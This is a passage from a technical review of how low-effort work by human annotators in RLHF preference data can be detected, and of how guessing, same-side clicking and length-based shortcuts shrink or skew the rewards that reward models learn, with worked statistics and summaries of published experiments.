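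Monitoring can also change annotators' incentives, depending on what the employer measures. A speed target adds to the pressure from a piece rate to work quickly. A target for agreement with other annotators can discourage people from reporting what they find. For example, an annotator might notice a false claim in the longer of two responses but expect 70% of colleagues to miss it and choose that response. An honest choice of the shorter response would then match a randomly picked colleague only 30% of the time, so the annotator has a reason to choose the longer one. This would raise agreement but make the labels worse. Agreement checks also cannot reveal a bias that all the annotators share, a point Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make about strain under common working conditions.

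## Detecting low-effort annotation

A preference label doesn't show how much work went into it. To find out who is satisficing, developers can plant test pairs with known answers among the real ones, or look for suspicious patterns in an annotator's choices, timing and written reasons. Each check can miss an annotator who takes shortcuts or flag one who doesn't.

Survey researchers use many of the same checks to detect careless respondents. They seldom know for certain who was satisficing, so they have trouble measuring how often the checks are wrong. For annotators who follow a simple rule, such as clicking at random, we can calculate the checks' error rates without having to measure them.

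In the table, a conflict pair is one in which a surface cue points to one response and quality points to the other.

| Check | Statistic | Mainly catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention test | Share of obvious items answered correctly | Guessing, same-side clicking | Skimming |
| Exact repeat | Share of pairs with the same choice both times | Guessing | Same-side clicking, choosing by length |
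| Flipped duplicate | Share of pairs with the same response chosen in both orders | Guessing, same-side clicking | Choosing by length |
| Conflict pair | Share of pairs with the better response chosen | Choosing by a surface cue | Cues that no test pair covers |
| Left choices | Share of all choices on the left | Frequent same-side clicking | Guessing, alternating sides |
| Run length | Longest run of choices on one side | Short spells of same-side clicking | Guessing |
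| Response time | Seconds per pair, compared with text length | Choosing before there was time to read | Slow but careless work |
| Written reason | An auditor's rating | Empty or copied reasons | Reasons invented afterwards or written by a chatbot |
| Agreement | Share of choices that match other annotators' | Guessing | Shortcuts that the others share |

### Attention tests

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes the checks used for Community Alignment, a dataset of about 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 annotators. Annotators chose among four responses to each prompt, and their first ten tasks were training. In training, 9.4% of the tasks were attention tests, in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. For example, if the prompt asked for a school science essay, the other responses might be a recipe, a joke and advice on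 booking a cruise. The team removed people who failed two or more tests. It also held back each group of 500 annotators until the group had passed at least 85% of its tests.

These rules probably let some guessers through. Someone who clicks at random picks the relevant response a quarter of the time. If the tests were placed at random among the ten tasks, each annotator would see about one on average, and a guesser would fail two or more only about 15% of the time. The rule for groups is also lenient. If attentive annotators passed every test, a group could reach 85% with a fifth of its members guessing (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85).

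Attention tests are even less likely to catch weak satisficing, because an annotator who only skims can still notice a recipe where an essay should be. Hosking and colleagues' participants, for example, rarely missed a response that belonged to a different prompt, but they overlooked most of the factual errors in assertive responses. Harder test items would catch more skimming, but they would also flag more honest annotators, as Schroeder and colleagues' tagging checks may have done.

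Another kind of test item contains two identical responses. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used such items in a study where annotators rated how similar two responses were, so the right answer was obvious. In a preference comparison, the right answer would be "about the same". If the form has no such option, nobody can fail the item, but it isolates order effects because the responses differ only in position.

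### Repeated pairs and flipped duplicates

Developers can also show an annotator the same pair twice and see whether the choice changes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their choice more often when their first preference had been strong. After three days, ten people repeated 34 of their 46 "much better" choices (74%) but only 17 of their 29 "slightly better" ones (59%).

Some inconsistency is normal when two responses are close. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which is still worth learning from. That person would make the same choice twice in a row only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

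A flipped duplicate, which repeats a pair with the positions swapped, catches annotators who always click the same side. They pass an exact repeat because they pick the same response both times. The next table compares four annotators on exact repeats, flipped duplicates and conflict pairs. The last column assumes that the longer response in each conflict pair is the worse one.

| Annotator | Same response on exact repeats | Same response on flipped duplicates | Chance of passing 20 flipped duplicates | Better response on conflict pairs |
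|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 90% | 99.8% | 95% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 5.8% | 50% |
| Same-side clicking | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Always choosing the longer response | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

To pass, an annotator must choose the same response in at least 14 of the 20 flipped duplicates. A guesser does so with probability

$$\sum_{k=14}^{20} \binom{20}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx 0.058$$

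The same sum with a consistency of 0.9 gives 0.998, so a careful annotator fails about 0.2% of the time.

The 90% rate is an assumption that holds only for fairly clear pairs. Annotators reach it if they pick the better response about 95% of the time, which requires a reward gap of about 2.9. At 68%, the overall rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an honest annotator would fail the same test 47% of the time. A developer may see a rate higher than 68%, because participants in that study could also answer "about the same" and had three days to forget their reasoning.

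The test becomes nearly useless for identifying guessers when honest annotators' consistency drops from 90% to 68%. Suppose 100 of 1,000 annotators guess and the rest are honest. If honest annotators are 90% consistent, the test flags 94 guessers and about 2 honest annotators. If they are 68% consistent, it flags the same 94 guessers and about 420 honest annotators, so fewer than one in five of the flagged annotators is guessing.

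Developers can avoid most of these false alarms by repeating pairs that differ clearly in quality, but annotators who skim will be consistent on those pairs too. If a pair reappears too soon, annotators may also recognise it and repeat their answer.

Reversing the order of a pair helps detect low-effort annotation only when annotators are choosing between the two responses. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* reports that annotators gave stable similarity ratings when they saw pairs again in reverse order after a substantial delay. But two responses are equally similar in either order, so an annotator who rated every pair a 3 would look perfectly consistent.

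### Pairs in which length and quality conflict

An annotator who always chooses the longer response gets a perfect score on flipped duplicates (pairs shown again with the responses in reverse order), higher than the careful annotator's score. Only conflict pairs, in which the longer response is clearly worse, reveal this shortcut.

Suppose a developer uses ten such pairs and requires eight correct choices. A careful annotator who picks the better response 95% of the time fails about 1% of the time, and a guesser passes about 5% of the time. Someone who always picks the longer response gets none right. The test also catches people who use the shortcut only sometimes. An annotator who judges half of the pairs carefully and picks the longer response in the rest chooses correctly in 47.5% of conflict pairs and passes about 4% of the time.

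If the shorter response were better in every test pair, an annotator who always chose the shorter one would get a perfect score, so the developer also has to include pairs where the longer response is better. The developer needs separate pairs for confident tone, formatting and agreement with the user, since an annotator who chooses by tone may do well on pairs that test for length.

Good conflict pairs are difficult to write because the flaw must be serious enough to outweigh a genuine preference for detail, and annotators must be able to find it with the time and tools they have. Many of Hosking and colleagues' participants would have failed a test made from assertive responses with factual errors. A low score on such a test means that the annotator's labels are unreliable for factual accuracy, but the annotator didn't necessarily skip checking and may have looked for errors without finding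 any.

A developer could reuse some material from existing experiments, such as Sharma and colleagues' pairs about common misconceptions, or add factual errors to the wordier or more flattering answers from Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment. Experts would still need to confirm which response in each pair is better.

### Left choices and long runs

If a developer randomises the positions, the better response is on the left about half of the time. A careful annotator should therefore choose left about half of the time too. For $L$ left choices out of $n$, the test statistic is

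$$z = \frac{L - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

Choosing left 130 times in 200 gives $z = 30/7.07 = 4.2$, which would hardly ever happen by chance. We would expect this count from an annotator who clicked left on 60 pairs without reading them and judged the other 140 properly (60 + 70 = 130).

The more annotators a developer tests, the more honest ones it will flag by chance. The usual 5% level flags anyone with $z$ above 1.96 or below −1.96, which here means at least 114 left choices or at most 86. It would flag about 25 of 500 honest annotators. A 0.01% level moves the limits to 128 and 72. It would still flag the person with 130 left choices, but would have only about a 5% chance of flagging any of the 500 honest annotators. False alarms also add up across checks. If a developer ran eight independent checks at the 5% level, 34% of honest annotators would fail at least one.

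Honest annotators may also share a tendency to favor the response in one position. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second response won about 53% of the pairs that had a winner. If position caused all of that imbalance and affected every annotator equally, the 5% test would flag about 75 of the 500 annotators instead of 25. Developers can avoid this by comparing each annotator with the group's average instead of 50%, but widespread same-side clicking would then be harder to detect.

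A short lapse can be hard to detect from the share of left choices. Someone who judges 180 pairs properly and then clicks left on the last 20 will choose left about 110 times in 200, which gives a $z$ of only 1.4. The run of 20 is far more suspicious. Among honest annotators who judge 200 pairs in random order, about 17% will have a run of at least ten on one side and 0.6% a run of at least 15, but fewer than one in 5,000 will have a run of 20. An annotator who alternates between left and right would pass both checks. Counting switches would detect them, since they would change sides 199 times and an honest annotator about 100 times.

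Runs of identical answers are easier to interpret in paired comparisons than in sentiment labels like those Abdulmumin and colleagues studied, because randomising the positions of the two responses makes each side equally likely to hold the better one.

### Response time

Annotation time can show that an annotator didn't read a pair in full. A typical pair in HelpSteer3-Preference has about a thousand words, so an annotator would have to read 2,000 words a minute to finish it in 30 seconds. Choosing that quickly doesn't prove satisficing, because one response may fail in its first line, but this explanation is much less plausible if the annotator takes 30 seconds on nearly every pair.

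At less extreme speeds, annotation time is a poor measure of effort. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) analysed MultiPref, a preference dataset with 227 annotators and four judgments per pair. Time mostly followed text length, with a correlation of 0.47 for the median annotator. Its correlation with consensus, or how strongly the four annotators agreed on a pair, was only −0.05 across the whole dataset. For the median annotator, that correlation was −0.08, or −0.05 among pairs of similar length.

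The negative sign means that quick choices tended to have slightly more consensus. Psychologists would expect this, because people decide faster when they have a strong preference. If quick choices were mostly careless, they should have had less consensus. Strong preferences and carelessness may both be speeding up choices in MultiPref, with largely offsetting effects on consensus. If so, we could infer little from a choice's speed alone.

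Kaufmann and colleagues also trained reward models to treat an annotator's faster choices as stronger preferences. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, these models scored 47.2%, compared with 47.7% when the team ranked the choices at random and 52.6% with ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Measuring strength by agreement among annotators instead raised the score to 55.6%. One likely reason response time did poorly is that MultiPref's annotators also rated several qualities and justified their choices, and the recorded time includes that work. Time might be more informative on a form that asks only for a choice.

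The correlation between annotation time and length suggests a better check than speed alone. People who read both responses should take longer over long pairs, so an annotator whose time doesn't depend on length may not be reading. With 200 pairs, an annotator whose true correlation is 0.47 would rarely show a correlation of zero by chance. Kaufmann and colleagues did not use the correlation as a check, and it would miss annotators who read half of each response.

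Turner and colleagues' survey results suggest that slow work isn't necessarily careful. Annotators who know that fast choices look suspicious can also leave the page open for a few minutes before they click.

### Written reasons

Zhang and colleagues asked Community Alignment's annotators to justify every choice during training and 28% of their annotations afterwards. Auditors rated a sample of the reasons as high, medium or low quality. A group could leave training only if at least 85% of its reasons were of medium or high quality. Later, the team removed annotators who repeatedly gave poor reasons, copied and pasted their reasons, or seemed to have written them with AI.

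Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 people who had failed multiple checks, about a tenth as many as the people whose comparisons are in the dataset. The team doesn't say how many failed each kind of check. Some of those removed may have been satisficing, while others may have misunderstood the task or written poorly.

This check could be less reliable for the comparisons in languages other than English, about two-thirds of the total, because annotators had to write their reasons in English so that the vendor could audit all of them. Someone who reads carefully in Hindi or Italian might write a thin reason in English, or use an AI tool to translate a good one.

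The team counted two poor reasons as grounds for removal. A fixed limit like this becomes stricter the more someone works. For the median annotator, who made 67 comparisons, 28% would be about 19 reasons. If auditors read all 19 and rated 5% of an honest annotator's reasons as poor, that person would reach the limit about 25% of the time, compared with about 2% for someone with only five reasons. A limit on the share of poor reasons would be fairer to people who do a lot of work.

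Even a good reason doesn't prove that the annotator weighed the responses before choosing, since some workers in Wu's experiment gave specific reasons for a response they had just rejected. Asking for reasons is therefore a better way to identify annotators who can't say anything specific about either response than to confirm that the others judged carefully.

### Agreement with other annotators

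An annotator who guesses agrees with any other annotator half of the time, so low agreement is a possible sign of guessing. This sign is more reliable when the two responses in each pair differ more in reward. If every pair has a reward gap of 1, two careful annotators agree 61% of the time, and 200 comparisons are enough to tell most guessers from careful annotators. If the gap is 0.5, careful annotators agree only 53% of the time, and 200 comparisons are not enough to tell them from guessers.

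Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, show how much agreement varies in a different task. They paid crowdworkers to judge whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. Pairs of workers agreed on 56–69% of comments about contested topics and on more than 90% of clear-cut ones. An annotator who happened to receive many contested comments would look unreliable even after putting in as much effort as the others.

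The form also affected agreement. In an early trial with a single question, agreement was 0.175 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team then split the question in two, asking first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration and then whether it portrayed them negatively. Agreement in the next trial was 0.49 on a similar scale. The earlier low score may therefore have come from an unclear question rather than lazy workers.

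Hakimi and colleagues also had an expert label 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert matched the majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd had been unanimous. Developers could reduce false alarms by scoring annotators only on pairs where everyone else agrees, since an honest annotator will rarely disagree with the others on those pairs.

Measuring agreement between annotators would not catch shortcuts they share. Suppose annotators choose the more verbose response 69% of the time, the estimate for MultiPref's non-experts. Someone who always picked the more verbose response would agree with them 69% of the time, while two honest annotators would agree with each other only 61% of the time at a reward gap of 1. Someone who never checks content could therefore score higher than an honest annotator.

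According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic chose annotators for the preference data it described in 2022 mainly by the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, not by agreement. It did ban a few people whose work was very poor. The company hoped that diverse data would be worth about as much as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. This approach avoids penalising honest minority views, but it relies on most annotators making an effort.

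### Chatbots that pass the checks

An annotator who asks a chatbot which response is better can pass nearly all of these checks. A good chatbot will recognise an off-topic response and usually prefer the same response when the order changes. It can also spot many of the errors in conflict pairs and write a specific reason for its choice. The share of left choices and the length of runs will look normal, and the time spent copying text will make the annotator look thorough.

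Developers can look for traces of copying, as Xu and Malkin did in their surveys. But annotators can avoid leaving them by photographing the screen with a phone, and an AI agent that operates the browser doesn't need to paste anything.

Comparing an annotator's labels with a chatbot's may help detect whether the annotator used a chatbot, if people and chatbots often disagree on the task. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where people judged responses to their own questions, a language-model judge matched their clear preferences only 59.6% of the time. An annotator whose choices matched that model 95% of the time would stand out. On questions with a clearly correct answer, a careful person would match a good chatbot almost that often, so the comparison couldn't identify who had used one. The developer also has to guess which chatbot the annotator used.

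The check is weakest against annotators who use a chatbot for only some pairs. They may judge the easy pairs themselves and give the chatbot the long or technical ones, where the developer most needs a human opinion.

### The privacy cost of tracking

Checks differ greatly in how much they reveal about annotators. A developer needs only the labels, their order and a code for each person to check flipped duplicates, the share of left choices and run lengths. To catch chatbot use, the developer may want to record the clipboard, internet addresses, open windows or the whole screen. These records can expose private messages and other work, including those of honest annotators.

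Preference data can be personal even without such tracking. Community Alignment asked annotators to talk to the model about something important to them, such as religion, family or politics, but to leave out names and contact details. It also collected each person's age group, gender, ethnicity, education and political orientation.

A few of these traits can be enough to identify someone. The dataset had 672 annotators in the United States, of whom 12.2% were 55 or older, 9.2% were Asian and 44% were women. If these traits were independent, about three people would have all three. Adding graduate-level education would leave about one. If a developer published such details alongside each annotator's labels and timestamps, a colleague or relative might be able to work out which labels a person gave and when they worked.

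This risk gives developers a reason to withhold the identifiers and timestamps that outside researchers need to study satisficing. As a compromise, a developer could publish each label's position in the annotator's sequence instead of the exact time, and leave out most demographic details. Researchers could still measure runs and consistency, but not the length of breaks or the time spent on each pair.

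## What a reward model learns from each shortcut

Some shortcut labels will pass every check and end up in the training data. Their effect on the reward model depends on which response the shortcut picks. Suppose a share $e$ of the labels comes from a shortcut that picks $A$ with probability $q$, and the other labels come from careful annotators who pick $A$ with probability $p$. In the training data, $A$ then wins with probability

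$$P = (1-e)\,p + e\,q$$

With enough labels, a Bradley–Terry model fits the gap $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$ instead of the true gap, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

| Shortcut | $q$ | Effect on the fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | ½ | Shrinks towards 0 |
| Same-side clicking, random order | ½ | Shrinks towards 0 |
| Same-side clicking, fixed order | 1 for the response on that side | Moves towards whichever model the developer always shows there |
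| "About the same", counted as half a win each | ½ | Shrinks towards 0 |
| Choosing the longer response | 1 for the longer response | Moves towards the longer response |
| Letting a chatbot choose | The chatbot's probability of picking $A$ | Moves towards the chatbot's preference |

If developers leave ties out of the training data, as NVIDIA did, a tie chosen to avoid a careful comparison wastes a label but doesn't shrink the gap between the two responses' learned rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) counted ties as half a win for each side and left out only the pairs that people said they couldn't compare.

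### Guessing shrinks the gaps

If a fraction $e$ of the labels are guesses, $A$ wins with probability $P = (1-e)p + e/2$, where $p$ is the probability that a careful annotator prefers $A$. With $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, $A$ wins 82% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1), and the learned reward gap between the two responses falls from 2.20 to 1.52. Always clicking the same side has the same effect when the responses are shown in random order.

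Guessing at a constant rate never makes the worse of two responses win more often than the better one, but it shrinks large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones. If annotators guess on 20% of comparisons, a gap of 0.5 keeps 79% of its size and a gap of 4 keeps 51%. Even a response that every careful annotator prefers will lose 10% of the time, so no fitted gap can exceed 2.20. But a lower choice scale shrinks every gap by the same factor.

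Christiano and colleagues allowed for this ceiling when they trained a reward model on people's comparisons of short clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They assumed that people answered at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes however large the difference between two clips is. They did not measure this rate, and their contractors needed only three to five seconds per comparison, far less than it takes to read two chatbot responses.

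Shrinking the rewards matters even if the ranking of responses stays the same, because policy training depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Lamparth and colleagues note that scaling the rewards is equivalent to changing the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling that penalty.

Guessing leaves the ranking itself intact only if annotators guess about equally often on all kinds of response. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry model trained on random pairs ranks responses by the average share of comparisons each one wins, which voting theorists call the Borda count. This holds even when something missing from the data, such as the annotator's identity or state of mind, affects the choices. Guessing at a constant rate moves every response's share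 towards 50% by the same proportion, so the order doesn't change.

Suppose annotators guess on half of the comparisons that involve a dense mathematical proof. A proof that should win 90% of its comparisons then wins 70% (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25) and ranks below a plain answer that wins 75%. Guessing also raises the win rate of bad proofs. Siththaranjan and colleagues' guarantee that noise preserves the ranking holds only if the noise is the same for every response. Annotators who guess mainly on long or technical texts break that condition.

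### A shared rule shifts them in one direction

Suppose that 20% of the labels come from annotators who always choose the longer response. If two responses are equally good, the longer one wins 60% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2), and its learned reward is 0.41 higher. More data won't remove this error. Increasing the number of labels for such a pair from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the estimated difference from about 0.20 to about 0.02, but the estimate still centers on 0.41 instead of zero. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's calculation for annotators under strain works the same way.

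| True lead of the longer response | Fitted lead with 20% guesses | Fitted lead with 20% "choose the longer" |
|---|---|---|
| −2.20 | −1.52 | −0.94 |
| −1.00 | −0.78 | −0.34 |
| −0.40 | −0.32 | +0.08 |
| 0 | 0 | +0.41 |
| +1.00 | +0.78 | +1.29 |
| +2.20 | +1.52 | +2.44 |

Guessing moves every number towards zero. The shared rule moves every number in favour of the longer response, and in the third row this gives the worse response the higher score.

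The shortcut of picking the longer response also skews how the reward model ranks many responses. If 20% of labels follow this rule, the longest response in a set wins 68% of its comparisons when careful annotators would prefer it in 60% (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2), and the shortest wins only 56% when they would prefer it in 70% (0.8 × 0.7).

The Bradley–Terry model has no term for an annotator's shortcut, so the shortcut's effect on choices ends up in the fitted rewards. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes the general danger. If a person repeatedly fails to choose a preferred option because of a systematic bias, a method that treats the failures as random errors may infer that the person doesn't want it.

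### Why close pairs matter most

A shared rule reverses the fitted order only when the true gap is small. If a fraction $e$ of labels follows "choose the longer", the longer response gets the higher score whenever it is worse by less than $-\ln(1-2e)$. This limit is 0.22 for 10% of labels, 0.51 for 20% and 0.92 for 30%. The rule also distorts larger gaps, as the table shows, but the better response still gets the higher score.

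If satisficing theory is right, annotators are also more likely to take shortcuts on close pairs, because the difference is harder to find. The share $e$ may therefore be highest on the pairs where a given share damages the ranking most.

Developers can't simply drop the close pairs. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that a reward model trained only on the pairs with the strongest preferences soon fitted its training labels almost perfectly by learning surface patterns. The better response in such a pair probably differs from the worse one in many visible ways, so the model can tell them apart without learning much about content.

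A rule also has no effect on pairs in which the cue is the same in both responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measures annotators' bias towards agreement with the user only on pairs where one response agrees and the other corrects the user, because only those pairs can shift the reward towards agreement. An average over a whole dataset can make the bias look negligible if most pairs don't differ in the cue.

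### Taste or shortcut?

If the longer of two equally good responses wins 60% of the time, a fifth of the labels may come from annotators who take a shortcut and pick the longer one, or all the annotators may read carefully and mildly prefer longer responses. The reward model learns the same reward gap of 0.41 in both cases.

The two explanations give different win rates on other pairs. When the longer response is worse by 2.20, it wins 28% of the time under the shortcut and 14% under the mild taste. But a developer can use this difference only if they know from another source that the true gap is 2.20. Even then, 28% would also fit a group in which a fifth of the people really want the longest answer, regardless of its quality.

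*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines a model of how people choose as identifiable if unlimited labels would recover a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. A model that allows for both tastes and shortcuts isn't identifiable unless it restricts one of them. Similarly, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when people have different preferences, even unlimited comparisons can't always show which response they value more on average, because a choice doesn't record how strongly the person prefers it.

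The problem also arises outside annotation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that any behaviour is compatible with any preferences, given a suitable account of how the person turns preferences into actions. Someone who always picks the longer response may prefer long responses, may prefer short ones but choose badly, or may have no preference and follow a habit. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because "wants the opposite and always fails" is about as simple as "wants what they choose". They conclude that inferring preferences requires assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which behaviour alone can't supply.

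A developer who removes the effect of length from a reward model is therefore judging what annotators should want. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, which presents a method for doing this, acknowledges that it is an open question whether human preferences are entirely independent of length.

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this result for a person who repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the outcomes. If the person mistakes a fifth of failures for successes, an option that works half of the time will seem to work 60% of the time (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5). The person will then act exactly like an unbiased person whose option really works 60% of the time, and an observer who sees only the choices can only guess which of the two is biased.

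Biechy and colleagues showed that an observer can detect confirmation bias by forcing an option to fail many times in a row. An unbiased person abandons the option, while a biased one explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. This test can miss biases that don't depend on what the person already believes. The theorems are about repeated choices, not annotators, but they support changing the task, for example by planting pairs in which length and quality conflict, instead of collecting more ordinary labels.

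Showing annotators the same pair again in reversed order doesn't separate taste from shortcut, because both produce consistent choices. The reward model's accuracy on held-out labels doesn't separate them either. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) warns that a model can score almost perfectly on this test by relying on features that merely correlate with what people want. If the held-out labels come from the same annotators, learning their shortcut raises the score. When the two responses in each pair are equally good, a model that favours length would match 60% of the held-out labels in the example above, compared with 50% for a model with no length preference.

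### Swapping labels on purpose

Researchers have tested the effect of bad labels by adding errors to preference data. None of these experiments used labels known to come from satisficing annotators.

In the most detailed study, Wu randomly swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to half of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. Wu trained two language models as reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), repeating each condition five times for DeBERTa and three times for Gemma. Wu tested every model on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

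Swapping does twice as much damage as guessing. A swapped label always contradicts the original choice, but a guess does so only half of the time. If a share $s$ of labels is swapped, then

$$P = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p) = (1-2s)\,p + s$$

This is the guessing formula with $e = 2s$, so swapping 10% of labels is equivalent to guessing on 20%.

| Labels swapped | Equivalent share of guesses | Fall in DeBERTa's accuracy (percentage points) | Correlation of reward with length |
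|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 40% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 60% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 100% | 17.4 | 0.15 |

Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model gives the chosen response the higher score, changed little until the labels were pure noise, when it fell to chance. The reward margin, the average difference in score between chosen and rejected responses, shrank much sooner. Wu estimates that DeBERTa's margin halved when 16% of labels were swapped and Gemma's when 33% were, which correspond to guessing on about a third and two thirds of the labels. The lost margin has practical consequences, because models trained on heavily corrupted labels were also worse at picking the best of several responses.

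The formula predicts these results only roughly. A model that matched the labels exactly would lose half of a small gap with 25% of the labels swapped, and half of a gap of 2.20 with 19% swapped. DeBERTa's figure is close to this range, but Gemma kept more of its margin than the formula predicts. Real reward models don't fit each pair exactly, and Wu's were trained for only one pass through the data.

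Individual predictions also changed more than accuracy did. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa's predictions differed from those of the model trained on the original labels on about 11% of test pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably appear between any two training runs, even with identical labels.

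Wu reports that the correlation between reward and length grew from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with pure noise (half the labels swapped at random), but the first figure is a Pearson correlation and the second is a rank correlation, so they aren't comparable. The Pearson correlation rose to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped, then fell to 0.15 at 50%, where the scores hardly differed from one another. The rank correlation of 0.39 must have come from the model itself or the way Wu trained it, because labels swapped at random half of the time contain no information about length.

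The rise from 0.16 to 0.29 suggests that a reward model can learn an easy feature like length from labels that are too noisy for it to learn subtler ones. If so, guessing may shift rewards towards surface cues, although the formula predicts only shrinkage. *PaTaRM* (2025) proposes instead that randomly flipping 10–20% of labels stops a model from relying on superficial patterns. Wu's results count against this for length, though the two projects trained different kinds of reward model.

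### Errors on the hardest pairs

Wu also swapped the labels on 30% of the pairs, chosen by margin. Swapping the pairs with the largest margins left the signal largely intact, but swapping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it in both models. DeBERTa disagreed with the original model on 23% of test pairs in the first case and 40% in the second. The second figure is almost as high as when Wu swapped half of all labels at random.

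This is surprising, because if careful people split 55 to 45 on a pair, reversing its label should matter little. One possible explanation is that a small reward model can score two responses almost equally even when a person can clearly tell which is better, for example when one contains a subtle error. The labels on such pairs carry information that the model can't get from easier pairs.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* improved its reward model by flipping the labels of the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength. This seems to contradict Wu, but the two results are compatible if "lowest" means different things. A low score difference can be close to zero, or it can be negative, which means the model scores the rejected response higher. *Secrets of RLHF* describes its lowest pairs as incorrect, so flipping them would have repaired mistakes, whereas swapping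 the pairs that Wu describes as ambiguous would have added mistakes.

Annotators who guess on hard pairs should do less damage than Wu's targeted swap, because half their guesses will match the careful choice. They would get nearly all of the hard pairs wrong only if they followed a misleading cue, such as the assertive tone that led Hosking and colleagues' participants to miss factual errors.

When annotators choose by length or tone, their errors depend on the text. Wu's main experiment swapped labels at random, so it can't show what a reward model learns from those shortcuts. Wu also had to treat the original HH-RLHF labels as correct, though Wu estimated that 10–15% of them were already wrong. If some of those errors follow a shared rule, the test labels reflect that rule too. The experiment measures how much damage a given share of bad labels does, but not how large that share is in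 real datasets.

### Why reward models seem robust to noise

In other experiments, reward models tolerated random errors well. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with arbitrary ones, as if annotators had guessed, rather than swapping them. Accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were arbitrary, to 75.7% when half were, and to 53.2% when all were. Accuracy fell most on difficult chat and reasoning questions, and stayed high on safety questions unless every label was arbitrary.

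These results agree with Wu's because random errors can shrink the gap between two responses' scores without changing, on average, which one scores higher. Accuracy depends only on which one scores higher. Shen and colleagues found that flipped labels pushed the predicted probabilities towards 50% without reversing them, which is the shrinkage that Wu measured as a falling margin. In one dataset, flipping 30% of the labels even reduced the average error of the predicted probabilities from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably because the original model had been overconfident.

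Large datasets also help, because a developer with far more labels than necessary can lose most of the information in them before accuracy drops much. For close pairs, swapping a share $s$ of the labels multiplies the information in them by $(1-2s)^2$. At 30% swapped, Wu's 160,800 pairs carry about as much information as 25,700 clean ones, and at 40% about as much as 6,400. Shen and colleagues found that 10,000 examples, or a tenth of a dataset, were often enough to reach a reward model's usual performance on RewardBench.

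Reporting accuracy as a percentage of a model's best accuracy can also make the model look more robust than it is, because guessing already scores 50%. A model that drops from 70% accuracy to 55% keeps 79% of its best accuracy but loses about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

The effect of random errors also depends on the kind of randomness. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from a noiseless judge's choice. The trend found with noiseless labels persisted, though less cleanly, and the paper suggests that more samples are needed for the noise to average out. But Bradley–Terry noise is the easiest kind for a reward model to handle, because the errors fall mostly on close pairs and occur at exactly the rates that the training method assumes.

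In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared random errors with errors that follow a rule. They changed the same share of HH-RLHF labels either at random or selectively so that shorter responses won more often. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model. The policy's probabilities imply a reward for each response, so accuracy can still be measured.

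| Labels flipped | Accuracy, random flips | Accuracy, flips favouring shorter responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by 1 point when the flips were random and by nearly 12 points when they followed length. The exact figures are uncertain, since accuracy was lower with 10% of labels flipped by length than with 20%, but random flips lowered accuracy less at every rate. Cho and colleagues also tested Dr. DPO, a variant designed to withstand noisy labels. With 20% of labels flipped, its accuracy was 64.2% when the flips were random but 49.2%, slightly worse than guessing, when they followed length.

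## Whether reward models and policy training amplify the shortcuts

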